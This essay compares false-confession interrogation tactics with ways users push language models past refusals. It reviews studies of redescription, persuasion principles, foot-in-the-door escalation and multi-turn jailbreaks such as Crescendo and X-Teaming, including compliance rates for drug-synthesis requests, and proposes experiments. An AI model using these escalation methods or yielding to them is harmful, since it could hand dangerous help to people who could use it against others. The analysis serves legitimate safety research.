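Fred Inbau and his coauthors on the Reid manual reply that minimization doesn't inherently communicate leniency. They argue that suspects who expect leniency are engaging in "wishful thinking". If so, the hope comes from the suspect, and an interrogator who made no promises did nothing wrong.

Kassin and colleagues answer that readers with nothing at stake draw the same inference. Kassin and McNall's participants were not facing prison, but they still expected a lighter sentence after reading excuses. People also infer what a text leaves unstated when they read about burglars and bookshelves, so they don't have to be frightened suspects to make this kind of inference.

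The manual's defense of moral excuses has some merit, since they lowered sentencing expectations in Luke and Alceste's experiments without convincing readers that anyone had made a promise. But the manual overstates how much this helps the tactic, because a suspect who wrongly thinks the crime has become less serious is still deciding with a false understanding of the consequences. The defense is weaker still for appeals to honesty, which nearly half of readers took for an outright promise.

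### Redescribing a request to a model

With language models, the counterpart of minimization is redescription, in which a user presents a request as harmless, routine, academic or fictional without changing what they are asking for. This is most like the moral excuse, because it makes a request seem to belong to a safer category, much as an excuse makes a crime seem less serious. Sympathy seems to carry over less well, judging by the weak effect of emotional appeals in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

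An interrogator, however, plays down an act that has already happened and for which the suspect may go to prison, whereas a user plays down something the model has yet to produce, which would harm other people. The model faces no prison sentence, so a hint of lighter punishment has no obvious equivalent.

Framing can greatly affect whether a model refuses. *DeflectBench* (2026) tested how readily models write misleading arguments, such as personal attacks in place of an answer. It presented the same 80 claims in seven framings. GPT-5.5 refused almost every time when the user said they were running a political campaign or wanted to manipulate people, but almost never when the user framed the task as coaching. The subject of the claim mattered far less than the framing.

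These framings changed several things at once, including the user's role, the format of the answer and whether the request named an opponent, so the results don't show how much of the drop in refusals came from the innocent-sounding purpose. A lower refusal rate also isn't always a failure, since a debate coach might have a good reason to want examples of bad arguments.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the stated purpose. The researchers used a model to edit requests for help with scientific misconduct, changing one feature while keeping the others that affect refusal, and gave both versions to eight models. When they changed the user's goal from misleading others to improving the quality of a document, refusals fell only from 44.2% to 41%. The plausible range for this change runs from a drop of nearly ten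 percentage points to a rise of almost six.

This result is only slightly reassuring. It rests on 13 pairs of requests, and the editing model had refused to rewrite 40 of the original 200 requests, so some of the most troubling ones may be missing. More importantly, the models already helped more than half the time when the user's stated goal was to mislead people, which limited how many refusals an excuse could remove.

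The largest change in that study came from turning a request to do something into a question about whether doing it was acceptable. This isn't redescription as defined above, because the user is now asking for a judgment and not for the act. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to form on disputed topics. When users directly asked for an opinion, Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8.8%. When users argued a position instead, every model's refusal rate fell to 1% or less. This shows that a model may avoid a subject when asked about it directly but discuss it freely when the conversation takes another form. It doesn't show that arguing would get a model to provide prohibited help, since no one in the study had asked for anything dangerous.

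Wording can also change the reason a model gives for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing openly harmful words from a request changed the explanation given by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, even when the request's structure stayed the same. The paper suggests that once the model recognizes a request as harmful, it tends to keep refusing on safety grounds however the user phrases it. If that holds for larger models, redescribing a request would work mainly by keeping the model from recognizing the harm, and would have little effect when the harm is obvious from what the user wants produced.

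### When a stated purpose is information

A model that ignored every description of purpose would be safe from redescription, but it would often be useless, because context can settle what a request means. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) built training examples around words that look dangerous in isolation, such as "morphine" in academic chemistry and "targeted killing" in an international relations paper. It also paired requests about the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other asking the model to persuade people. Adding such pairs to a model's training sharply reduced mistaken refusals, while refusals of the requests it was meant to reject stayed high. Models can therefore learn to tell these requests apart when the difference is visible in what the user asks for.

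The case is harder when the user only adds a reason. Suppose a woman asks how fraudsters persuade older people to reveal their bank details, and says she teaches a class at her local library on avoiding scams. Her purpose makes an honest use more likely. The model can also infer from it that she would benefit from an account of the warning signs and what to do about them. If she then asks for a polished message to send to a named person, the class no longer explains the request. A fraudster could use the message equally well, whatever she said about the library.

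The logic of diagnosticity applies here too, so how much the reason should count depends on who else would give it. Imagine that 5 in 100 people asking an ambiguous question intend harm. If 60% of the honest askers and 30% of the ill-intentioned ones mention a teaching purpose, the ratio of the two rates is 2, and the share of ill-intentioned people among those who mention it falls from 5% to about 2.6%. The reason is therefore modest evidence of good intent. Suppose instead that the model first refuses and says that it could help with teaching. Anyone can then claim to be a teacher, and if both groups do so equally often, the ratio is 1 and the claim is no evidence of intent.

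A sentence that is simply information in an opening message can therefore become pressure after a refusal. Honest people clarify themselves when a model misunderstands them, so a late explanation doesn't prove bad intent. It deserves more weight when it changes what the person needs, or when the model can check it, than when the user replaces one innocent description with another and keeps asking for the same text. The possible harm also matters. Halving the share of ill-intentioned users may justify explaining how a common scam works, but not helping with something that one person could use to kill thousands.

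## Incremental commitment: small concessions before large ones

Minimization makes the consequences of an admission seem less serious. Incremental commitment splits the admission into parts, so that a person agrees to a small part before seeing the larger one. The experiment on eight language models could not show whether this works on them, because users pressed the same claim throughout. Other researchers have tested it, and the largest study found a big effect, but its comparison does not establish the cause.

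### The original experiments

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on the foot-in-the-door technique, which takes its name from the salesperson who only has to stop the door from closing. In the first, they telephoned women at home and asked each to let a team of researchers visit and look through her household products. Three days before this large request, some of the women had answered a few questions about the products they used. Others had only agreed to answer, or had only heard about the survey, and one group had received no earlier call. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) gives the share of each group that agreed to the visit:

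| Contact three days earlier | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Answered the questions | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer, but heard no questions | 33.3% |
| Only heard about the survey | 27.8% |
| No earlier call | 22.2% |

Each group had 36 women. The gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to be chance. The gap between answering the questions and only agreeing to answer them is seven women, which could be chance. The experiment therefore shows that earlier cooperation helps, but it is weaker evidence that the person has to carry out the small favor.

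Freedman and Fraser suggested three reasons why the technique works. Someone who has done a small favor may feel obligated, either to the person who asked or to their own idea of themselves. They may also have grown more interested in the subject. Or they may have lost an excuse, since a woman who has just answered a stranger's survey can't easily say she never does that kind of thing. In the second experiment a different person made the large request, and the technique still worked, so pressure from a particular caller can't be the whole explanation.

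"Compliance without pressure" (1966) studied people who were not under pressure. Police interrogation adds small steps to a situation that is already stressful, so the size of the effect over the telephone is weak evidence of its size in an interrogation room.

### From a first admission to a full account

Ofshe and Leo divide an interrogation at the suspect's first admission. The interrogator works first to get that admission and then to build a narrative. In the Reid technique, the alternative question marks the dividing point. Kassin and colleagues describe its purpose as getting an initial admission that the interrogator can then convert into a full confession.

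Minimization makes the first concession easier. A suspect who would never say he meant to kill someone may agree that it was an accident, because that is the milder of the two answers on offer. But in agreeing, he places himself at the scene. The interrogator can now ask where he was standing and what he did with the knife, questions that someone who denies being there has no reason to answer. Each reply adds a detail that the interrogator can assume in the next question.

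Michael Crowe was 14 when someone stabbed his sister Stephanie to death. Over several interrogations, police confronted him with false evidence until he concluded that he had killed her, though he was unsure how. "All I know is I did it," he said. He went on to confess and to implicate two friends. Prosecutors dropped all the charges after police found Stephanie's blood on a local drifter's clothing. Edgar Garrett's statements about his daughter grew in a similar way.

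These cases fit the foot-in-the-door pattern, but they don't show that the first admission caused the later ones. The false evidence that produced Crowe's first admission was still affecting him when he made the rest. Selection could also explain the pattern, since suspects who make a small admission may be the ones who were going to confess anyway. A first admission also changes a suspect's situation. Once he has said that it was an accident, the police will not send him home, and they will probably treat a retraction as a lie. Holding out over the details protects him much less than holding out did before he admitted anything, so he could reasonably give up the rest without feeling any need to be consistent.

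Direct evidence for this step in real interrogations is thin. Kassin and colleagues list the foot-in-the-door effect among the core principles of psychology that researchers knew before they began to study confessions, not as a finding about interrogation. Observers and surveys have documented that American investigators use the tactics in Reid's manual, but they haven't measured how much a first admission contributes to a full confession. The laboratory experiments on cheating and crashed computers didn't measure this either, because they recorded whether a student signed a single statement. To test the step, researchers could rerun the cheating experiment and ask a random half of the students for a minor admission first, such as having talked to their partner about the problem. If more innocent students in that half then signed the full confession, the small admission would be the cause.

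### Milgram's small steps

Kassin and colleagues pair the foot-in-the-door effect with Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which an authority figure's commands escalated gradually. In these experiments from the early 1960s, a researcher told each participant to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer. The shocks, which were fake but which the participant believed were real, started at 15 volts and rose in 15-volt steps to 450. Across 21 versions of the experiment, about 44% of 740 participants continued to 450 volts.

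Milgram's obedience experiments and interrogations both lack an obvious place to stop. A participant who has just given a 150-volt shock and balks at 165 must either find an objection that did not apply to the previous shock or accept that the previous shock was already wrong. A suspect who has admitted holding the knife faces a similar problem when asked about using it. In both settings, an authority decides what comes next and treats each completed step as settled.

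Milgram varied who gave the orders, how legitimate that person seemed and how near the victim was, but he kept the gradual increase in voltage in all 21 versions. The experiments therefore show how far people went by small steps, but not how many would have pressed the 450-volt switch if the researcher had asked for it first. Some of the obedience surely came from the researcher's authority, and the design doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the steps.

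Milgram's participants resemble a language model more than a suspect in that their compliance harms someone else. Continuing to press the switches harms another person, as does supplying dangerous help a little at a time, whereas a suspect who confesses harms himself.

### Seven principles of persuasion, three models

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether the techniques that persuade people also work on models. They used the seven principles of persuasion developed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was one of the researchers. Under "commitment", the foot-in-the-door technique, the model grants an easier request before the user makes the objectionable one.

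The team used three models with reasoning switched on: Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 mini from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. In every conversation the user asked for help making one of six regulated substances. For each principle, the researchers wrote one version of the request that used it and a control version that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination:

3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 versions × 500 = 126,000 conversations

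Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of those 21 increases were statistically significant.

| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Control | With the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier request, already granted | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Other people do the same | 57% | 76% |
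| Authority | A respected expert | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Little time left | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favor from the user | 24% | 31% |

Commitment accounts for a good part of the overall result. The average increase is about 12 percentage points across the other six principles, compared with 16 across all seven. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the table as a ranking, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle.

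The control column supports that warning. All seven controls asked for the same substances and were meant to contain no persuasion, yet compliance with them ranged from 19% to 57%. Seemingly minor differences in wording changed compliance about as much as the strongest principle did.

Four features of the design affect what the percentages mean. Meincke and colleagues chose substances on which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so 35.3% is not the rate at which these models help with drug requests in general. They also counted partial help, in which the model described an approach but held back key details, so fewer than 83% of the replies after an earlier concession were usable instructions. Another model graded the replies, and its scores correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters, which is good agreement but leaves room for error in individual cases. *Human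 psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the raters checked 70 conversations. Finally, the 126,000 conversations covered only six substances and a handful of wordings, so the figures are very precise for those cases but much less so for requests of this kind in general.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot the same team had run a year earlier on GPT-4o mini, an older model without reasoning. The user asked the model either for an insult or for help making a regulated drug. Taken together, the seven principles raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0% over 28,000 conversations. Commitment raised it to 100% for both requests, from 18.8% for the insult and 0.7% for the drug. Without persuasion, the model helped with the drug 0.7% of the time under one control wording and 99.9% under another, an even wider spread than in the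 later study.

The average increase fell from about 39 percentage points to 28 when the pilot included more insults and drugs. On the larger GPT-4o, persuasion helped only about half the time, partly because that model already complied almost always with some requests and almost never with others. In 2026, the average increase fell to 16 points. Meincke and colleagues think reasoning models resist better, but they changed both the models and the requests, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the drop.

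Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models sometimes notice a persuasion tactic and then comply much less than they would have without it, so the team had to make some of its appeals less obvious. The increases in the table therefore reflect fairly subtle persuasion, and clumsier appeals might have reduced compliance.

### What the control conversation left out

In the example Meincke and colleagues published for commitment, the control conversation consists of the final request alone. In the persuasive version, the user first asks about a related, easier case and the model answers in full. This doesn't match their description of the control prompts as similar to the persuasive ones in length, tone and context. In the pilot, they gave the scarcity control an opening exchange to match the one in its persuasive version, but they gave the commitment control none.

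The two versions therefore differ in several ways. One includes a concession, but it is also longer and has already established chemistry as the subject. It contains a worked answer to a similar problem, which the model could adapt, and it may make the user look like a student working through a list. Any of these differences could raise compliance, but only the concession is what psychologists mean by commitment.

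*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) suggests that the missing exchange may have made the effect look smaller than it was. Jordan gave nine models 60 questions that they often declined, each asking for an opinion on which institution of some type deserved a particular criticism. In one condition, the user first asked a neutral factual question about the same type of institution, and the model answered it. This exchange lowered compliance with the opinion question in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 percentage points.

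The nine models included the three that Meincke and colleagues used. Haiku 4.5 answered 29.8% of the questions when the user asked directly and 0.3% after the warm-up. GPT-5 mini fell from 46.0% to 11.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 14.2% to 3.7%. If drug requests behave in the same way, a control with a neutral opening exchange would have scored below 47%, and the concession would account for more than 36 points. They may not, because Jordan's questions asked for a contentious opinion and not for dangerous instructions. Still, the result makes it unlikely that just any friendly exchange on the right subject would have had the same effect as the concession, so the content of the first answer must matter.

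### Consistency with an earlier concession

The explanation closest to the human research is that a model tends to act in line with what it has already done. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found this tendency in a much simpler setting. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. Then they asked again, usually with advice that supposedly came from another model. They left the model's first answer visible in some trials and hid it in others.

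The model was less likely to change its first answer when it could see it, but only if the answer was presented as its own. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, the difference disappeared, with rates of 31.3% when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown.

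The model also wasn't simply copying its earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues gave it an easy task, judging which of two numbers was even, and replaced its first answer with a wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its actual answer. It kept its earlier answer mainly when an error was hard for it to detect.

A model that sticks to its answer about a city won't necessarily grant a larger request because it granted a smaller one. If models only followed their own precedents, a refusal should also make the next refusal more likely. Jordan tested this with the door-in-the-face technique, the reverse of foot-in-the-door, in which the user makes a large request, lets the model refuse it, and then asks for less. Compliance with the smaller request fell from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro but rose from 29.3% to 65.8% on Anthropic's Claude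 Opus 5.

Jordan's explanation is that each refusal covers a certain range of requests, and a model can grant requests outside that range without contradicting itself. This fits Jordan's finding that after models had refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, none became significantly more willing to supply a smaller amount of it, and Opus 5 became less willing. But Jordan's explanation doesn't show why an unrelated refusal made Opus 5 more compliant and Haiku 4.5 much less compliant. A general drive towards consistency can't fully explain the results if models from different companies react to their own refusals in opposite ways.

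Consistency is often a good reason to grant a request. If an answer was appropriate a moment ago and the next question hardly differs, refusing it looks arbitrary. But small changes add up, and the twentieth request can be very different from the first. A model will miss this if it compares each request only with the one before it, rather than also with the first.

### Continuation of a pattern in the text

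A model could also give more help after an earlier concession without treating the concession as its own. It predicts each reply from the text so far, and if that text includes a chemistry question with a full answer, a full answer to the next question is a likely continuation.

Jordan cites earlier work in which models became more willing to give harmful help after reading hundreds of examples of an assistant doing so. Other researchers inserted examples of refusals, and attacks then succeeded less often. The models had not written the examples in either case. According to Jordan, the earlier compliance in Meincke and colleagues' commitment test was also scripted. If so, the model was given a record in which it appeared to have granted the easier request, though it had not, and its situation is less like that of a woman who had answered a survey three days earlier.

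Kumaran and colleagues' experiment is evidence that continuation doesn't fully explain the effect, since the effect disappeared when the same answer was credited to another model. But continuation and self-consistency are not sharply distinct. People in books and online discussions tend to stand by what they have said, so a model trained on their writing could learn self-consistency as one more pattern to continue. Researchers can still test whether the effect depends on who made the concession.

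### More attempts

A long conversation also gives a user more chances. Suppose that a model grants a prohibited request 10% of the time, and that a user tries eight times, each try independent of the others. The chance that all eight fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or 43%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.9⁸ = 1 − 0.43 = 0.57

If a model has a 10% chance of giving prohibited help on each independent try, a user will succeed at least once in eight tries 57% of the time, and at least once in twenty tries 88% of the time. Researchers who compare one direct request with a long conversation, and count the conversation as a success if any reply contains the prohibited help, will therefore find a large "multi-turn effect" even if starting with small requests doesn't make the model more likely to comply.

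Interrogations have the same asymmetry, because a suspect has to deny the crime every time but a single admission is enough for a confession. In the cheating experiment, the accuser repeated his script up to three more times if a student refused to sign, and the reported rates include students who signed at any point.

The real figure can be lower than 57% for two reasons. First, an average of 10% may hide large differences between requests. If a model always grants a particular tenth of requests and always refuses the rest, eight tries succeed no more often than one. Second, tries within a conversation aren't independent, because every refusal stays in the context. Jordan found that an earlier refusal on an unrelated topic significantly lowered compliance on five of the nine models, by between 11.8 and 30.5 percentage points. On those models, a user would do better to start a new conversation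 than to ask again in the old one.

Repeated attempts can't explain Meincke and colleagues' commitment result, because the user in their published example makes the final request only once. But repeated attempts matter a great deal in research on attacks, where the user typically keeps trying until something works.

### How much of an attack's success is search

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how far the reported success of multi-turn attacks depends on the number of attempts. They tested five published methods for obtaining prohibited help over several turns, using the same 159 harmful requests for each. They first gave each method the resources its inventors had given it, with up to 50 exchanges. Then they limited all five to ten exchanges and three retries at any step, with no starting over.

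The researchers also varied the grader. Each method came with its own automatic test of success, and some of these tests were lenient. In a stricter comparison, an attack succeeded only if three different graders agreed that it had. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, show how much both choices mattered:

| Attack | General form | Original budget and grader | Small budget, original grader | Small budget, three graders agree |
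|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | Moves towards the goal, backtracking often | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | Escalates from small requests | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | Tries many different plans | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | Switches between several angles | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | Steers the conversation gradually | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

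On the small budget, the three methods that rely on backtracking, starting over or switching angles lost 43% to 57% of their success. The two that simply escalate, Crescendo and Foot-In-The-Door, lost little or nothing. This is some evidence that gradual steps help beyond allowing extra attempts. It isn't conclusive, because even the small budget allowed retries, and none of the five attacks simply repeated one plain request equally often.

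The attack named after the foot-in-the-door effect fared worst under strict grading. Even with its full budget, its success rate fell from 71.1% to 12.0% when all three graders had to agree. Gradual escalation tends to produce partial compliance, and graders disagree about whether that counts as success. The 83% for commitment also includes partial help, so it is subject to the same uncertainty.

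Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs many strategies. They ran one fixed strategy repeatedly, with random variation in the wording of the messages, and compared it with a method that used a new plan for every run. The two methods eventually had about the same success rate, but the fixed strategy reached it in fewer runs. Much of the apparent ingenuity in an attack may therefore be repetition with some variation. The quality of the messages still mattered more than any other component, and the most successful methods wrote each message in response to what the model had just said, as an interrogator does.

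Most of the early steps are reasonable requests, so refusing them would not be a good defense. Jordan took 265 requests that models had sometimes refused, all for usable material, and had them rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten versions on all four tries. A student and an attacker preparing to ask for more can send the same opening message asking how something works, and the model should answer it.

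### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Existing studies contain most of the parts for a decisive test. Every conversation would end with the same final request, made once, so that extra attempts could not affect the result. The opening exchange would vary, while the researchers held its length and subject constant. In one version it would be a neutral question, as in Jordan's warm-up. In another, the model would grant a smaller version of the final request. In a further version, the same small request and the same reply would appear in the conversation, but credited to another model, as in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. The explanations predict different results:

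| Opening exchange | If consistency explains the effect | If continuation explains it | If only attempts matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Small request that the model granted | Above baseline | Above baseline | Baseline |
| Same exchange, credited to another model | Baseline | Above baseline | Baseline |

To measure the effect of repeated attempts, the researchers would also send the final request alone in a series of fresh conversations and count how often at least one attempt in the series succeeded. They would compare this with the success rate of a gradual attack that used the same total number of messages. If the plain request succeeded as often, the gradual steps would not be making the attack more effective.

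The model would have to make the concession itself, because a scripted one would test only how the model responds to a record of a concession. But a model will sometimes refuse even the small request. Dropping those conversations would bias the comparison by leaving only the more compliant ones, just as studying only suspects who had made a first admission would. Jordan dealt with a similar problem by keeping every conversation in its assigned group, whatever the model's first reply.

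Researchers should test the effect of order separately. With five requests of increasing size, they could send the first four in random order in half of the conversations and from smallest to largest in the rest, keeping the largest request last in both. If models agreed to the final request more often after the ascending order, that would show that gradual escalation has an effect beyond that of the material accumulated in the context.

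The requests could be harmless ones that models often decline, such as requests for mild insults or blunt opinions, but researchers would then need to check the results on more serious ones. Jordan found that most of the uncertainty came from differences between questions, so 200 requests with 20 conversations each would be more informative than six requests with thousands of conversations each.

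Researchers could run only part of this experiment on people. They could vary the order of the questions and randomly assign some participants to make a small admission first. But they could not present a participant's own admission to them as someone else's, because the participant would remember making it.

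## Fatigue and the length of questioning

Leading a suspect from a small admission to a full confession takes time. By the end of a long interrogation, the suspect may have missed a night's sleep, heard the same accusation dozens of times, and spent the whole day away from anyone who might take their side. A language model can't lose sleep or be kept away from home, so if it gives way more easily late in a conversation, something else must be the cause.

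### How long interrogations last

According to Kassin and colleagues, observers in the United States and Britain found that the vast majority of interrogations last between about 30 minutes and two hours. In the survey of 631 North American investigators, respondents estimated an average of 1.60 hours for a typical interrogation and 4.21 hours for the longest they had conducted. Suspects in another survey gave an average of 1.49 hours.

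The interrogations behind proven false confessions lasted far longer. Drizin and Leo (2004) collected 125 cases in *False Confessions in the Post-DNA World*. Of these, 47 had a recorded interrogation time, and the mean was 16.3 hours. About a third of the 47 interrogations lasted six to 12 hours, and another 39% lasted 12 to 24 hours. These times include any breaks.

This comparison alone doesn't show that long questioning makes innocent people confess, because the length of an interrogation depends partly on what the suspect does. Interrogations are short when the suspect confesses in the first half hour or the police believe the suspect's denial. Long ones involve suspects who keep denying the crime to officers who remain sure of their guilt, and innocent people are probably overrepresented among these suspects. So even if long questioning does lead to false confessions, innocence may also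 make questioning longer.

The cases also differ in other ways. About a third of Drizin and Leo's false confessors were under 18, and 63% of those whose age was known were under 25. Young people may be more likely to confess however long the questioning lasts. Investigators presumably spend longer on a murder than on a burglary, and false confessions are more common in murder exonerations.

Most of the 125 cases had no recorded interrogation length. Reid's *Does an interrogation that exceeds 6 hours mean that the resulting confession was coerced?* (2011) reports 44 cases with a recorded length, not 47, and 81 without one. Lawyers and reporters may be more likely to mention the length when it is shocking, which would raise the average.

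Even so, the firm that teaches the Reid technique agrees in *New York Times article of false confessions* that excessively long interrogations make false confessions more likely, and it advises investigators to reconsider a suspect's status after four hours without progress.

To find out why length matters, researchers have to separate the effects of at least four things: lost sleep, isolation from support, repeated demands, and the wish for immediate relief. Suspects are isolated from the start, and a longer interrogation prolongs their isolation. In one experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, a physical stressor raised people's blood pressure and stress hormones more when they were alone than when they had a supportive companion. This shows that company eases stress, but not that people without it confess more often.

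### A night without sleep

Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of lost sleep directly in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*. They had 88 students work on computer tasks and repeatedly warned them never to press the Escape key, because doing so would supposedly destroy study data. About a week later, the students returned for a night, when half slept for eight hours in laboratory bedrooms and half stayed awake under supervision.

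In the morning, each student received a written account of their time in the laboratory, which falsely stated that they had pressed the key on their first visit. The researchers asked the students to confirm the account by typing their names. If a student refused, the researchers immediately showed them the account again and asked them again to sign.

| | Slept (44 students) | Stayed awake (44 students) |
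|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 8 (18%) | 22 (50%) |
| Signed at the second request | 9 | 8 |
| Signed in total | 17 (39%) | 30 (68%) |

At the first request, the students who had stayed awake were 2.75 times as likely to sign as those who had slept. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 4.5, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 11.8.

The table also shows the effect of repeating a demand without any loss of sleep. An immediate second request raised the share of rested students who signed from 18% to 39%, about two-thirds of the way to the 50% of sleepless students who signed when asked once.

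Lost sleep had a larger effect on students who, a week earlier, had tended to give the tempting wrong answers to three puzzles. Mood doesn't seem to explain the effect, since students who signed and students who refused reported similar feelings. Careless reading doesn't seem to explain it either, since excluding the two students who failed a comprehension check didn't change the results. Frenda and colleagues suggest that sleep loss makes it harder to foresee consequences, control impulses and resist suggestion.

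Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, argue that sleep loss could produce both main kinds of police-induced false confession: those the suspect knows are false and those the suspect comes to believe. An exhausted suspect may comply to get rest, and one whose memory and attention are failing may find it harder to reject false evidence. They mention Danial Williams, a sailor who, between five and six in the morning and after 11 hours of interrogation, falsely confessed to a murder.

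Krizan and Curran call the experimental evidence preliminary and note that nobody knows how much fatigue it takes to make a false confession more likely. A student who has been awake all night is more like Williams than like a suspect whom police question from nine in the morning until three in the afternoon.

Frenda and colleagues accused only innocent people, so they could not measure diagnosticity. But their result suggests that it would fall. At the first request, sleep loss multiplied the false confession rate by 2.75. To keep diagnosticity the same, it would have to multiply the true confession rate by 2.75 as well, which is impossible if more than about 36% of rested guilty people already confess:

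100% ÷ 2.75 = 36%

In the cheating experiment, 46% of guilty students confessed even when the experimenter used neither minimization nor a deal. The two experiments used different accusations, so comparing them gives only a rough indication, but questioning exhausted suspects seems unlikely to make confessions better evidence.

### Relief now, punishment later

A suspect who confesses gets immediate relief from the questions, while the punishment comes later and is less certain. People generally give too much weight to what happens soon. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* (Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which participants changed what they admitted about past misconduct to avoid an immediate nuisance, even though this raised their risk of a later consequence.

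In 2012 the psychologist Deborah Davis and Richard Leo proposed that suspects find the desire for relief harder to resist as questioning goes on because resisting takes self-control, a limited resource that hours of accusation use up. Their theory relies on a broader idea in psychology called ego depletion, which holds that exercising self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next.

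Ego depletion has not held up well in large replications. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) reports an effect of 0.06 standard deviations across 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. This result could be due to chance. With an effect that size, the average person who had just used self-control would do worse than about 52% of those who had not, compared with 50% if there were no effect. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) reports a statistically significant effect across 1,775 people in 12 laboratories, but it was still only 0.10 standard deviations.

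More recent evidence supports the theory better. *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a much more demanding first task, which lasted 30 to 40 minutes, and found an effect of 0.31 to 0.35 among 2,078 participants. Depletion may therefore require long, demanding effort, which is more typical of an interrogation than of a few minutes of laboratory puzzles.

Heemskerk and colleagues tested the theory in a setting closer to an interrogation. They asked students whether they had done each of 20 illegal or unethical things. In one group, every "no" led to 32 tedious follow-up questions, and students were told that many "yes" answers would lead to a meeting with a police officer. Each student in a second group was paired with one in the first and answered the same follow-up questions, but their own answers had no consequences. A third group had neither the extra questions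 nor the consequences.

Afterwards, the students worked on anagrams that had no solution, and the researchers measured the students' remaining self-control by how long they worked before giving up. Across two experiments, the averages were 8.5 minutes for the first group, 10.0 for the second and 10.9 for the third. Only the gap between the first and third groups was statistically significant in the full sample. The extra questions had no clear effect on their own.

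The second experiment also tested whether low self-control leads to more admissions. Some students did the anagrams before the interview, which should have left them less able to resist. In the group that faced consequences, these students admitted to 4.4 behaviors on average, compared with 5.1 for students who did the anagrams afterwards. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, although the difference could be due to chance. The anagrams may not have been draining enough, as Heemskerk and colleagues suggest.

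Davis and Leo's theory is therefore plausible but unproven. There is some evidence that questioning with consequences makes people give up sooner on a later task, but these experiments gave no evidence that this makes them admit more. The researchers also didn't know which admissions were true.

A simpler explanation for part of the effect of time may be that suspects learn that denials don't work. At the start, an innocent suspect can reasonably hope that a firm denial will settle the matter. After ten hours of denials that changed nothing, the suspect has good evidence that another one won't help. Confessing can then look like the only way out, even to someone whose self-control is intact.

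### What length changes for a model

A long conversation can affect a model only through its context. As the context grows, the developer's standing instructions become a smaller part of it. A 300-word instruction is half of the context when the user's first message is also 300 words long, but only 0.5% of a 60,000-word conversation. The instruction's influence may not shrink as much as its share of the context, because developers can train models to give such instructions priority. Some products also shorten or summarize old messages when a conversation grows too long, and a summary can leave out a condition that the user set at the start.

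Mistakes also accumulate. Suppose a model helping someone plan a household budget misreads their weekly rent as monthly. Every later total depends on that figure, and the user may make decisions based on those totals and then tell the model about those decisions. This is one way a model can "get lost in multi-turn conversation", to use a phrase from the title of a 2025 paper by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues.

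A model's own replies can make such mistakes harder to correct, because it may stick to an answer it recognizes as its own, as in the experiment on city latitudes. A long conversation contains many such answers, and some depend on others.

### Testing length separately from escalation

None of this shows that a conversation's length itself makes a model more likely to provide prohibited help. Li and colleagues tested whether attacks spread over a conversation succeed because a longer conversation weakens a model's safeguards, regardless of its content, or because of how the attacker organizes the requests.

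In their first experiment, they used 100 harmful requests and four models. They made each request once, repeated it with small changes in wording after every refusal, or built up to it gradually from harmless related topics. The two longer methods had the same limit of ten exchanges. These are the shares of requests that succeeded:

| Model | Asked once | Repeated after refusals | Built up gradually |
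|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Across the four models, repetition raised the average success rate from about 24% to 27%, while gradual escalation raised it to 73%. On GPT-4o, ten repeated requests succeeded at least once 18% of the time, whereas ten independent tries with a 12% chance each would have done so 72% of the time. The model probably refuses some requests consistently, and each refusal also stays in the context.

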